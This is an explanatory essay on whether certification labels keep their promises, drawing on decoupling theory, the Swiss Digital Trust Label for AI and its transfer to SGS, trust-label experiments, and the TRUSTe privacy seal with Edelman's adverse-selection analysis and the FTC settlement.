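# Certification labels and actual conduct: whether audits and enforcement make labelled organisations keep their criteria

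## What a label promises and how the promise can be empty

A certification label is a mark used to show the public that a product, service or organisation meets stated criteria. Examples include the blue Energy Star sign on a refrigerator and the fair-trade sign on a packet of coffee. Similar labels have begun to appear for artificial intelligence, where the criteria may concern privacy, fairness, safety or human oversight of automated decisions. Most labels involve some form of certification, in which a body other than the label holder examines the holder and issues a certificate. The amount of examination varies a great deal. The European Union has about 230 sustainability labels, and the European Commission's *Green claims* page reports that half of all green labels offer weak or non-existent verification.

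A label's owner may really have awarded it to an organisation that ignores its criteria. People interviewed about a trust label for AI worried about this and spoke of "empty promises". The phrase covers several failures, and audits and penalties can help a good deal with some of them but hardly at all with others.

### Why buyers need a label at all

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the classification to Phillip Nelson, who separated search goods from experience goods in 1970, and to Darby and Karni (1973), who added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a shirt, before paying, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, after eating it. The buyer of a credence good, such as a car repair, may never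 be able to judge it. The driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part, and perhaps not even whether the mechanic fitted one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite some evidence that buyers get services they don't need: a Department of Transportation survey which estimated that more than half of auto repairs are unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to undergo one of seven major operations.

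Software belongs in the same class, and a later paper, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, lists it beside medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) divides the hidden qualities of AI into two groups. The first, "credence attributes", show up only as a trend over many observations, which is a slightly looser use of the term than the economists'. A person whom a lender's model turns down cannot tell from one refusal whether the model treats women worse than men, though somebody with ten thousand refusals could. The second, "Potemkin attributes", do not show from outside at all. For example, only information from inside the company can settle whether a developer tested a system thoroughly before release.

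A label is a way to have someone inspect a firm and report the result in a form buyers can understand at a glance. It also gives careful firms some reward for care that their customers would otherwise never notice.

### Who does what, and who pays

A full scheme has five parties. In most schemes money and authority run between them roughly like this:

| Party | Task | Usual source of its money | What it can take away |
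|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Writes the criteria and owns the label | Licence fees from certifiers or label holders, sometimes public funds | The right to use the label |
| Accreditation body | Confirms that certifiers are competent and impartial | Fees from certifiers, sometimes public funds | A certifier's accreditation |
| Certifier | Decides whether an applicant meets the criteria and issues the certificate | Fees from applicants and label holders | The certificate |
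| Auditor | Gathers the evidence on which the certifier decides | The certifier, or the applicant directly | Nothing |
| Label holder | Keeps the criteria and shows the label | Its customers | Nothing |

At nearly every level, the party being examined pays the examiner. The auditor has seen more of the organisation than anyone else in the chain but can only write a report.

People use the words audit, certification and accreditation loosely, which helps companies that have little evidence to offer. An audit gathers evidence, weighs it against criteria and ends in a report, which the company may be free to keep private. Certification is the certifier's decision to attest publicly that the holder meets the criteria. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, describes an independent evaluation as the prerequisite for a certificate.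 Accreditation applies only to the certifier. A company that advertises itself as "accredited" usually means that it holds a certificate, and outsiders have to check separately whether its certifier is accredited.

Standards bodies also classify assessments by who carries them out. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17000:2020 Conformity assessment* distinguishes first-party assessment by the organisation itself, second-party assessment, typically by its customer, and third-party assessment by a body independent of both. Only a third-party audit offers the public much assurance, and even then the label holder often pays for it.

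The scheme owner can also be the certifier under ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, according to ERA's *Scheme owner*, a glossary entry from the European Union's railway agency. The same body then writes the rules, applies them and depends on fees from the organisations that pass.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) forbids traders to display a sustainability label, meaning a voluntary mark about environmental or social characteristics, unless a public authority established it or a certification scheme supports it. The scheme must be open on fair terms to every trader able to comply, and its owner must consult experts and stakeholders about the requirements. The scheme must also provide for suspending or withdrawing the label when a trader breaks those requirements, and a third party independent of both the scheme owner and the trader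 must monitor compliance. A mark for fair AI might fall under these rules, since the preamble counts respect for human rights and equal treatment among social characteristics. Member states had to apply the rules from 27 September 2026. In a press release the next day, *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, the EEB, a federation of environmental groups, complained that too many governments were late in writing them into national law.

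### A certification from application to withdrawal

Suppose a company that sells clinics a chatbot for answering patients' questions wants a label for trustworthy medical AI. One criterion requires a nurse to read, within an hour, every conversation the software marks as urgent.

The company applies, and the application fixes the scope of the certificate: which product, which version, which sites. The public seldom reads the scope, and it matters. If the company also sells a chatbot to insurers and left it out of the application, the certificate has no bearing on that product, whatever the logo on the company's home page may suggest. (For environmental claims the European Directive bans this move outright: a trader may not present a fact about one part of the business as a fact about the whole.)

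An auditor then reviews documents, such as the written procedure for urgent conversations, the nurses' rota and the training records. These show little more than that the company has thought about the criterion. The auditor learns more from a site visit or test, by interviewing nurses and comparing time stamps in a sample of the logs, or by typing invented symptoms into the chatbot to see who reacts. The auditor reports any shortfalls as findings, which certifiers commonly grade as major or minor. The company has some weeks or months to correct them and send evidence. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit should then review the file and make the decision. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, puts the stages in the same order in a draft standard on certification schemes: selection and determination, then review, decision and attestation, then surveillance.

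Surveillance is necessary because a certificate covers years of conduct but rests on evidence from a few days. Certificates for management systems, which cover an organisation's procedures, typically run for three years. The auditor returns about once a year for a surveillance audit, which is shorter than the original one, and renewal depends on a fuller audit at the end of the term. If the auditor finds a serious failure during surveillance, or the company refuses to let the auditor in, the certifier can suspend the certificate. The company must then stop using the label until it resolves the problem, and if it does not, the certifier withdraws the certificate. The field's current vocabulary, ISO (2020), also has separate terms for a certificate's expiry and restoration. Outsiders can track these changes only if the certifier or scheme owner keeps a public register that lists suspended and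 withdrawn certificates as well as valid ones.

### Three empty promises

Suppose the medical chatbot's label instead required the company to "use AI responsibly and put patients first". No conduct could break this criterion. An auditor can ask for a policy on responsible use, and the company will produce one. NTIA's *Market Development* (2024) quotes the legal scholar Gary Marchant and co-authors, who say the broad wording of voluntary rules makes compliance "difficult to objectively determine". A fair test of any criterion is whether somebody can describe, before the audit, an observation that would count as a breach. The European Directive makes a similar distinction. It treats "climate-friendly packaging" as a generic claim, which a trader may not make without proof of excellent performance, but treats a statement that all the energy used to make the packaging comes from renewable sources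 as a specific one. If no observation would count as a breach, the scheme owner has to rewrite the criterion, because an audit cannot fix it.

The rule about the nurse is much better, because a log entry can show that the company broke it. Suppose nurses read urgent conversations within the hour on weekdays, and at the weekend too during the week of the auditor's visit, but nobody reads them on other Sundays. Audits are meant to catch this. Whether they do depends on whether the company knew the date, who chose the sample, and whether the auditor took the logs from the system or was emailed a spreadsheet. Drawing on the management literature, Cihon and colleagues advise that assessment be continuous and that qualified independent assessors collect their own evidence, because applicants have a strong incentive to mislead them. They add that failure must damage the holder's reputation or sales.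 Without a penalty, the company can leave Sundays unstaffed even after an audit finds the gap.

A third criterion requires the chatbot to open every conversation with a notice that it is not a doctor. It does so in every conversation the auditor samples, so the auditor correctly reports full compliance. But patients stop reading the notice after a day or two, and some put off seeing a doctor because of what the chatbot told them, which the public thought the label ruled out. Stricter audits and heavier fines would make the notice appear more reliably but would not prevent these delays. To discover the failure, somebody has to collect outcome data, which measure what the criteria are meant to change and are gathered independently of the audit. Here that would mean finding out how many patients delayed treatment.

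### Decoupling

Long before anyone certified software, the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan had a theory of such failures. They argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many of their formal rules because others expect them to, whether or not the rules help with the work. When the rules conflict with the work, the organisation keeps them on paper and leaves daily practice unchanged, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. This can happen without anyone being cynical. Staff and outsiders assume one another's good faith, inspections become ceremonial, and information about results becomes scarce. A hospital, for example, can report how many patients it treats and say little about how many it cures. The theory closely fits certification that relies on documents.

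Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that the gap between policy and practice had drawn attention away from the gap between means and ends, which they considered more prevalent and more consequential. In a means-ends gap, the organisation does what its policy demands, but the policy does not serve its goal. The unread conversations on Sundays are an example of the first gap, and the unread notice is an example of the second. A criterion too vague to break does not fit easily into this scheme, since practice cannot depart from a policy that commits nobody to anything. Cihon and colleagues count overly abstract criteria as a mismatch of means and ends. That is defensible, but the remedies differ, because a vague criterion has to be rewritten, whereas somebody has to measure the notice's effect.

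Wijen (2014) argues in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* that closing the gap between a scheme's rules and label holders' practice can widen the gap between that practice and the scheme's goal. The argument concerns fields in which outsiders have trouble seeing what organisations do, tracing causes and measuring results. Scheme owners in such fields fear cheating, so they write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives to them. But the underlying problem has many causes and differs from place to place, so uniform rules suit it badly. They also discourage label holders from reaching the goal by a better route. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, describe a similar shift in their review of the research. They report that as monitoring grows, organisations put more of their policies into practice,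 and the remaining failures are increasingly practices that do not achieve their goals.

Wijen's argument is conceptual, and it seems weakest where a scheme owner can write the desired result into the criteria, for instance as a maximum error rate. Such a criterion is both concrete and close to the goal, but it only works if somebody can measure the result, which is difficult in an opaque field.

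### An early case for certifying AI

Cihon and colleagues argued for AI certification in 2021, when principles for ethical AI were multiplying and outsiders could not tell who followed them. They said certification would let organisations that kept their principles take credit for it and would expose those that didn't. This would counter "ethics washing", which is announcing ethical goals to improve one's reputation and then ignoring them. As evidence, they cited studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. The studies had found that certified firms were more likely to have environmental practices in place, and that firms with those practices performed better environmentally.

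That is encouraging, but Wijen's wider survey of studies of sustainability standards had called the evidence inconclusive. Some studies found a benefit, some a modest one, and others no effect or a negative one. Correlations also don't show whether certification improved the firms or better firms sought certification. A label that is easy to get may instead attract less trustworthy firms, as happened with the TRUSTe privacy seal.

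Cihon and colleagues sorted seven AI programmes and proposals into four types and used their own judgement to rate how well these kept conduct in line with the label. They gave low ratings to self-certification of AI systems, because of its conflict of interest, and to certificates for individuals, because what a person learns about AI soon goes out of date. They rated third-party certification of organisations highly because it could borrow established audit methods. They also conceded that methods for verifying fairness, explainability, safety and security were still under development, and recommended that schemes emphasise matters such as ethics training for developers, which would stay relevant as the technology changed. But a company can train all its staff and still release a harmful system.

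Two of the seven show how much the designs differed. A Danish labelling programme for IT security and responsible use of data, then in preparation, was to have a single organisation, funded by certification fees, set the criteria, review the applications and carry out limited audits. Cihon and colleagues saw a moral hazard in this, and the arrangement would fail the independence test in the European Directive wherever that test applies. Malta's scheme had stronger checks. A government authority reviewed each AI system for a particular use, an accredited auditor confirmed the review, and in most cases the system had to contain a component that logged its activity and stored the record on Maltese territory. The scheme opened in the summer of 2020, but nobody had applied by the following May.

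## The Digital Trust Label: a trust label tested on users of AI

The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss label for digital services, attracted more organisations than Malta's scheme, which had no takers in its first months. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation in Geneva, launched the label in January 2022, and its early holders included a telecoms company, a reinsurer and the Swiss postal service. Researchers have since used the label to study how such a mark affects people's trust in AI.

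*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) describes how the scheme worked at the time of the study. A company applied for the label for a single digital product or service, such as a chatbot. An outside auditor checked the service against 35 criteria: twelve on security, eight on data protection, nine on reliability and six on "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment and automated decisions. The auditor reported on each criterion, a committee of auditing experts double-checked the report, and the company had to fix any shortfall before it got the label. The label lasted three years, with two audits in that time.

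### Trust before and after the label

Scharowski and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who had heard of AI but did not work with it. They then surveyed 302 Swiss adults, matched to the census by age and gender. Each respondent picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison), and rated both from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the label and asked respondents to rate the same two systems again, this time with the label.

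| Average rating (0 to 100) | Without the label | With the label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.1 | 4.6 |

Statisticians would call these effects small to medium. Even with the label, respondents trusted the high-stakes systems less than they had trusted the low-stakes ones without it. There was also no comparison group that gave two sets of ratings without seeing a label, so part of the rise may come from respondents who guessed what the researchers hoped to find. (The foundation that owned the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample. The researchers state that they designed and analysed the study independently.)

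A more basic limit is that the study cannot show whether label holders keep their criteria, because the AI systems were hypothetical and nobody had audited them. Trust rose when people saw a label, and it would presumably have risen just as much if the labelled system had broken all 35 criteria.

The interviewees wanted assurance that the criteria were not "empty promises", and they wanted auditors with no financial ties to the companies they audited. Some feared that a label with no figures on accuracy would encourage "blind trust". When the survey asked who should award such a label, 49% of the answers named the government, 37% a non-governmental organisation and 5% a company.

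The criteria also did not always match what people expected from their names. Eleven of the 12 interviewees indicated that the security criteria covered what they had expected. Nine indicated this for data protection and eight for reliability, but only two did for fair user interaction, which the survey respondents rated as more important than reliability. A company could therefore keep every criterion, and an auditor could confirm it, while most of the public believed that the label meant something else.

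### Later experiments

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that randomly assigned people to see an AI system with or without an invented label for trustworthy AI. This design avoids the weakness of asking the same person twice. In the first experiment, 128 people, mostly young and living in Germany, imagined applying for a job through a system called MyJob. Those who saw the label rated the system's competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale. The second experiment, with 232 people, added a longer label listing the European Union's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which raised trust more than the plain label did. In the third, with 846 people who roughly represented the British population, the label again raised both trust and the intention to use the system.

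The effect seems reliable in direction but not in size. The plain label raised ratings of competence by 0.95 points in the first experiment and by 2.06 in the second, although the job system, the label and the method of recruitment were the same. The longer label raised them by 2.63 points in the second experiment and by 0.77 in the third. De Almeida and colleagues found that the stakes made no difference, whereas Scharowski and colleagues had found larger effects where the stakes were high.

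In the third experiment, people rated an unlabelled system as less competent if they had first rated a labelled one, giving it an average of 3.9, against 4.2 from people who had seen no label. The researchers had told everyone that the second system "has not received a certification label", which few companies would announce, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary life. If it does occur there, a careful company without a label loses some trust when a competitor displays one, whether or not the competitor deserves its label.

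*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) reports that an experiment by Magdalena Wischnewski, one of its co-authors, and others found no evidence that AI labels increase trust. Wischnewski's team suggested that labels help most with systems that people find moderately trustworthy, and do little for systems that people already trust or distrust. This fits the Swiss survey, where the larger gains were in ratings that began near the middle of the scale. It could also explain why stakes did not matter in the British experiment, where trust began near the middle in both conditions. However, neither study was designed to test this idea.

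Neither Scharowski's team nor de Almeida's showed participants a label holder that had broken the label's criteria. Their results therefore don't show how much trust a company would lose if an audit exposed a breach, and many voluntary labels rely on that loss as their penalty.

### Three criteria and the evidence they demand

The foundation revised the criteria in 2024, largely to deal with generative AI, raising their number from 35 to 43. The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) range from rules that a clerk could check to rules worded so loosely that hardly any company could break them.

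Under Criterion 22, a user who asks for their personal data must get access within 30 days, along with a copy, the names of any third parties that have received the data, and the legal basis for holding it. An auditor can check the dates in a sample from the company's log of requests, and an outsider with an account can test the criterion by sending a request. Criterion 13 sets an equally exact deadline, 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, but it is harder to audit because the auditor must first find the breaches. If a company never recorded a breach, its files will show no violation.

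Criterion 25 is procedural. It requires "policies in place to review and update the systems" so that they meet standards of fairness and non-discrimination. An auditor would check the policy itself and, if demanding, the minutes of past reviews and a list of what changed afterwards. But the criterion does not specify a standard of fairness or require the system to meet one on the day of the audit. A hiring tool that favours men could pass as long as its owner reviews it on schedule. Two other criteria that the foundation added for AI have a similar weakness. One requires a policy on improving accuracy, and the other requires "best efforts" to stop a trained system from leaking personal data.

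Criterion 39 requires that the service "shall not be designed to exclusively cause user addiction", which is so vague that it is nearly impossible to break. An auditor would need evidence of what the designers intended, such as internal memos or tests of which version kept people on the app longest. Even a memo showing that they meant to hook users would not prove a breach if the app also played music or delivered news, because addiction would not be its exclusive purpose. The second half of the criterion, which requires easily understood information about addiction risks during set-up, is much better because anyone can check it by opening an account.

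The revised catalogue also differs from what people in the 2023 study had in mind. Scharowski and colleagues gave a ban on price discrimination based on users' data as an example of fair user interaction, but the 2024 catalogue has no criterion on price discrimination.

The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Update and Next Steps* reports that someone at an earlier consultation suggested trying the criteria on a "polarising" company to see whether it would get the label. The foundation referred the idea to its expert committee. Its actual test partners were seven willing organisations, including AXA, IBM Switzerland and Booking.com, which made the trial a weaker test of whether the criteria can keep a bad company out.

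Auditors must use the catalogue together with interpretation guidelines and a Code of Practice. A document like the Code of Practice would normally contain a scheme's rules on complaints about label holders and on suspending or withdrawing the label. The catalogue contains no such rules, and neither does *Digital Trust Label Certification*, the web page where SGS, a large Swiss testing and certification company, now offers the label. Criterion 33 requires label holders to deal with users' complaints in good time and provide for dispute resolution, but those complaints go to the company. Users cannot learn from either source where else to report a broken criterion or what the penalty would be.

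### The auditor becomes the owner

SGS had been the label's main auditor from the start. According to its own *Indicating Trust and Transparency* (2022), it also "played a decisive role in developing the label", so it was never a complete outsider. But at first it could not award the label. Gädig (2021) explained in *Digital Trust Label*, an update on the foundation's website, that SGS would audit and make a recommendation, and that the foundation would take the final decision "to remain independent". According to the Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label*, a committee of independent experts also reviewed the audit reports and made its own recommendation.

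This arrangement had weaknesses. Two of the committee's three members in 2022 worked for the same consultancy. The foundation also had a motive to approve applicants. In the update that announced its role as final judge, it said it hoped to have at least two test partners certified in time for the launch. At a public event in 2022, summarised in *Digital Trust Label* by the University of Zurich's Digital Society Initiative (DSI), André Golliez of the Swiss Data Alliance pointed to a possible lack of transparency in how companies got the label. Still, the auditor could be overruled by a body that did not sell audits.

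On 22 January 2025 the foundation announced that it was transferring the label to SGS. SGS already audited applicants, so it is now both scheme owner and auditor, and it appears to be the certifier as well. SGS says on its web page that a "panel of specialized experts" reviews each audit before the label is awarded, but does not say who appoints the panel or whether its members work for SGS. The page still describes SGS as the "main audit partner" and advertises 35 criteria, so parts of it may date from before the transfer.

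Applicants also paid for audits before 2025, with the usual conflict of interest, but the label no longer has a separate owner with the power to refuse. SGS now gains if more companies want the label and controls how hard it is to get. International rules for certifiers allow this. However, the European Union's directive on sustainability labels may apply because the label has criteria on non-discrimination. If it does, SGS cannot do the monitoring itself.

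SGS's stated safeguards are mostly assurances. In *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label* (2025), SGS promises to expand the label's reach "while maintaining rigorous standards", and a regional manager commits the company to preserving the label's credibility. The announcement does not mention any separation between the staff who sell audits and the people who decide on awards, or an outside body that could reverse a decision. Later that year, SGS (2025) quoted its chief executive calling digital trust "a key growth pillar" and SGS an "independent partner". SGS has a strong incentive to be careful, since a scandal over one small label could damage a name it uses in 115 countries, but outsiders cannot inspect that incentive as they could a published rule.

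The transfer also goes against what the public said it wanted, since few survey respondents chose a company to award the label. Fischer and colleagues found similar concerns when they interviewed 16 people who work with AI about a different kind of label, which graded AI models on accuracy and energy use. Nearly half raised concerns about the labelling body's objectivity. One thought somebody might bribe it, and another recalled companies that had deceived organic labelling schemes.

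### Who holds the label now

The Swiss Digital Initiative's *Launch of the Digital Trust Label* names the telecoms company Swisscom and the reinsurer Swiss Re, both test partners, as the first holders. The foundation's *WEF 2022* (2022) reports that UNICEF Switzerland & Liechtenstein became the label's first non-profit organisation later in 2022, and the German insurer wefox its "first European use case". The foundation listed labelled services on its website and gave each a certificate with a tamper-proof QR code, so that anyone could check a claim.

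SGS's announcement of the transfer names Swiss Re, Swisscom, Swiss Post, Cisco and wefox as early adopters, but gives no total. SGS's certification page has no register of holders and no list of suspended or withdrawn labels, so an outsider cannot tell from these two pages how many services hold the label today or whether any has lost it. Labels awarded at the launch in January 2022 would have expired in January 2025, the month of the transfer, and the announcement does not mention whether Swisscom and Swiss Re renewed theirs.

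## TRUSTe: a privacy seal that was rarely checked

The TRUSTe privacy seal began appearing on American websites in 1997. For years one organisation wrote the criteria, assessed the applicants and collected their fees, much as seems to happen with the Digital Trust Label now. TRUSTe's founders included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, and companies that wanted to head off privacy regulation by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC endorsed private seals as an alternative to regulation in 1999. By January 2006 TRUSTe had 1,554 certified sites, and companies including Microsoft and eBay advertised their certification. TRUSTe published its member list, so the economist Benjamin Edelman could check how those sites behaved.

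### Fees, self-certification and complaints

To carry TRUSTe's seal, a site paid up to $7,999 a year, certified its own practices, disclosed what personal information it collected and how it used it, and agreed to take part in a complaints process called Watchdog (Edelman, 2009, *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*). The criteria put few limits on what a site could do with the information. According to a press report that Edelman cites, TRUSTe at first required only that a site have a privacy policy. Some later rules repeated existing duties. For example, federal law already required a way to unsubscribe from emails, and the card networks already required sites to encrypt credit card numbers.

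TRUSTe had a small staff with little apparent ability to detect violations, so it depended on users to report them. Its fact sheet listed two revoked certificates in ten years. Users submitted 3,416 complaints between January 2003 and 2006. TRUSTe concluded that none required a member to change its practices or privacy statement, and none led to an on-site audit.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2006), the working draft of the study, rejects the "tough-dog theory" that TRUSTe revoked few seals because only honest companies applied, since others expected to be caught and punished. Outsiders had repeatedly found violations that TRUSTe had missed. In 2004, after complaints about a company called Gratis Internet, TRUSTe investigated and cleared it. The New York Attorney General later found that Gratis had sold the names and contact details of 7.2 million users,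 which its privacy policy forbade.

### When a label is informative

Suppose a user thinks that a site is trustworthy with probability p and then notices the seal. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the new probability:

g × p / [g × p + b × (1 − p)]

Here g is the share of trustworthy sites that have the seal, and b is the share of untrustworthy sites that have it. The seal should raise the user's trust only if the new probability is greater than p. Dividing both sides by p and multiplying by the bracket gives:

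g > g × p + b × (1 − p)

Subtracting g × p from both sides leaves g × (1 − p) > b × (1 − p), and therefore:

g > b

In words, trustworthy sites must get the seal more often than untrustworthy ones. This condition doesn't depend on the user's original opinion, so it is the same for trusting and suspicious people. It is equivalent to requiring that certified sites be trustworthy more often than uncertified ones, which is an easier comparison to make.

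If a certifier handed out seals at random, the two sides would be equal and the seal would give users no information. The inequality can also reverse because of adverse selection. The usual example is insurance, which appeals most to people who expect to make a claim. Likewise, the operator of a dubious website may want a trust seal more than an honest operator does, and can get one if the requirements are easy to meet.

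### Edelman's comparison

To apply the test, Edelman used data on how sites behaved from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software visited websites, entered a new email address in each form it found and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloads on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware. Edelman matched the results for about half a million of the most visited sites with TRUSTe's membership list.

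| SiteAdvisor's finding | With the seal | Without the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

About 0.38% of untrustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.17% of trustworthy ones, so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to hold it. A user who knew that 97.5% of popular sites were trustworthy should have lowered that estimate to 94.6% for a site with the seal. The great majority of certified sites were still trustworthy, which may help explain why few people noticed that sites with the seal were riskier.

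Certified sites might differ from others in ways unrelated to the seal. Edelman tested this with probit regressions, which estimate how each factor shifts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, here whether a site is trustworthy. The coefficient for the seal was −0.36 with no controls, −0.30 with a control for traffic, and −0.28 with a further control for the type of web address (.com, .org or other). A more serious concern is that TRUSTe's members ran complex sites, which can fail SiteAdvisor's tests in more ways than a static page can. Among sites with forms or downloads, the coefficient shrank to −0.19 but remained statistically significant, so complexity seems to explain some but not all of the gap.

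The share of untrustworthy members also rose over time, from none of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 to 1.8% in January 2000, 2.6% in January 2002 and 3.4% in January 2006. The last figure is below 5.4%, apparently because it covers all certified sites and not just the most visited. Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he judged all of them by their recent conduct. If some bad sites of 1999 had closed or reformed by 2006, the early membership looks cleaner than it was.

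BBBOnLine, a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, did better, with only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1.0%) untrustworthy. Applicants had to belong to a local branch of the Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. They also paid up to $7,000 a year, so charging the companies it certifies does not by itself force a certifier to be lax. But the evidence that BBBOnLine's seal was informative is weak. At the average rate, about seven of its sites would have been untrustworthy, and the difference between three and seven could be chance. Among complex sites, the estimated link between the seal and trustworthiness was negative, though also not statistically significant. The stricter process was also slow. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applicants, and closed the programme to new applicants before Edelman's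 study was published.

### How a worthless seal survives

In theory, a seal like TRUSTe's should disappear: users learn to ignore it, sites stop paying for it, and the certifier goes out of business. Edelman's 2006 draft gives two models of why this may take a long time.

In one of them users learn slowly. Sites are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the certifier earns the same fee for each one it certifies. It starts with a high cutoff, Q₁, and then drops to a lower one, Q₂, for good. Each year users revise their belief about the worst certified site, giving weight ρ to what they believed before and 1 − ρ to the truth. In year t they believe that its quality is:

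Q₁ × ρᵗ⁻¹ + Q₂ × (1 − ρᵗ⁻¹)

Suppose the cutoff falls from 0.8 to 0.2, ρ is 0.9, and users ignore the seal once they believe the worst site is below 0.5. Their belief does not fall that far until year eight. The certifier collects fees from 80% of all sites for six years, whereas an honest cutoff of 0.5 would have brought in fees from 50% of them forever. With these numbers, cheating is more profitable for any certifier that values a dollar next year at less than about 85 cents today.

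This model explains a poor seal but not one whose holders are worse than average, because every site above the cutoff buys it, including all the best ones. Edelman's other model explains why some good sites stay away. It assumes a steady supply of new users who believe in the seal, and a site buys the seal if:

visitors × profit per sale × share of naive visitors × rise in their chance of buying > cost of the seal

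An obscure site gains much more from a seal than a famous shop, whose visitors would have bought anyway. A strict certifier would require an obscure site with something to hide to change its business, but self-certification lets it get the seal with much less change. Users also have trouble learning from experience, since spam may arrive long after they filled in a form and they may not know which site caused it.

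The certifier has its own reasons to keep standards low. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, showed that under a range of conditions a certifier without competitors profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. It can still take a large share of the gains from trade, even though buyers in the model are not naive. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, also find in their model that the certifier's most profitable design withholds some information. Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, but it did not in TRUSTe's case, where a stricter competitor closed its programme.

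### TRUSTe's reply

TRUSTe (2006) answered on its blog that its processes were rigorous. It said that 12% of applicants failed on average, and that every applicant that passed had to change its policies, practices or website first. It also said that it monitored members through "email seeding" as well as complaints, and that complaints had led it to expel Gratis Internet publicly before New York sued the company. That is hard to reconcile with Edelman's reading of the Watchdog reports, which was that no complaint led to a revocation. But the published reports were carelessly prepared and may have been incomplete.

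Edelman had named four certified sites as examples of untrustworthy ones. TRUSTe replied that two had left the programme, that it had listed a third, FunWebProducts, by mistake, and that the fourth would have to submit its software to a new certification scheme. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman pointed out that one of the departed sites had held the seal for at least 13 months and the other for at least eight. A test address given to one of these two, Maxmoolah, had received 485 emails a week from many different senders. TRUSTe's list had also included six near-identical sites from the owner of FunWebProducts. Even if TRUSTe had listed all seven by mistake and all seven were among the 50 untrustworthy sites, the share of certified sites that were untrustworthy would fall only to 4.7%, still nearly twice the share among uncertified sites.

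TRUSTe's better objection was that SiteAdvisor was not "an authority on privacy". Edelman's own comparison of the rules confirms that TRUSTe did not restrict spyware in downloads or the volume of email. A site could therefore send its users large amounts of spam and still meet every criterion, if its privacy policy allowed it. The study shows that the seal was a poor guide to what Edelman thought users cared about, which is the gap between means and ends that Bromley and Powell described. It does not show, and could not have shown, that certified sites broke TRUSTe's rules more often than other sites would have.

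Other research looked at privacy directly, with mixed results. Edelman cites Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon, who scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of certified sites allowed more invasive data collection than those of uncertified sites. But Karim Jamal and colleagues studied 34 well-known certified sites and found that they tended to do what their seals promised. Both findings could be right, because well-known sites have their own reputations to protect. None of these researchers tested the certifier by applying with a site that failed its criteria, as government investigators later tested Energy Star by submitting fake products.

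### The missed reviews

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe over deceptive statements about its seals. TRUSTe's published rules required every holder to be recertified each year. The annual review was supposed to catch changes in a company's privacy policy, ownership or business model, such as a switch to advertising. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2015), TRUSTe skipped this review in more than 1,000 instances between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also said that TRUSTe, which had become a for-profit company in July 2008, recertified companies whose privacy policies still called it a non-profit, in some cases until the autumn of 2013.

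TRUSTe told The New York Times (2014) that the missed reviews were "less than 10 percent" of those due and involved customers with multi-year contracts. Its chief executive, Chris Babel, said that 90% of these customers had two-year contracts and so had a review every other year. This makes the failure smaller than the headline number suggests, but also more systematic, because TRUSTe was selling contracts on which it skipped a check that it promised the public.

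The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2015) required TRUSTe to pay $200,000. This was less than $200 for each missed review, and about what 25 customers paid in a year at the top rate Edelman had reported. TRUSTe neither admitted nor denied the charges. The order, which runs until at least March 2035, forbids TRUSTe to misstate how or how often it evaluates companies, its own corporate status and independence, or who takes part in its programmes. For ten years, TRUSTe also had to give the FTC a sworn annual account of how it assessed members of its children's privacy programme. It also had to keep records of complaints and disciplinary action in that programme. The FTC said that each later violation could cost up to $16,000. Consumer groups, including the Center for Digital Democracy, challenged the settlement, but the commissioners approved it unanimously.

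The FTC could act because TRUSTe had made a precise promise about its own work. A certifier that promised only "regular" reviews would have been much harder to catch. The complaint does not allege that any company TRUSTe failed to review had broken the criteria, so the case does not show what the missing checks would have found.

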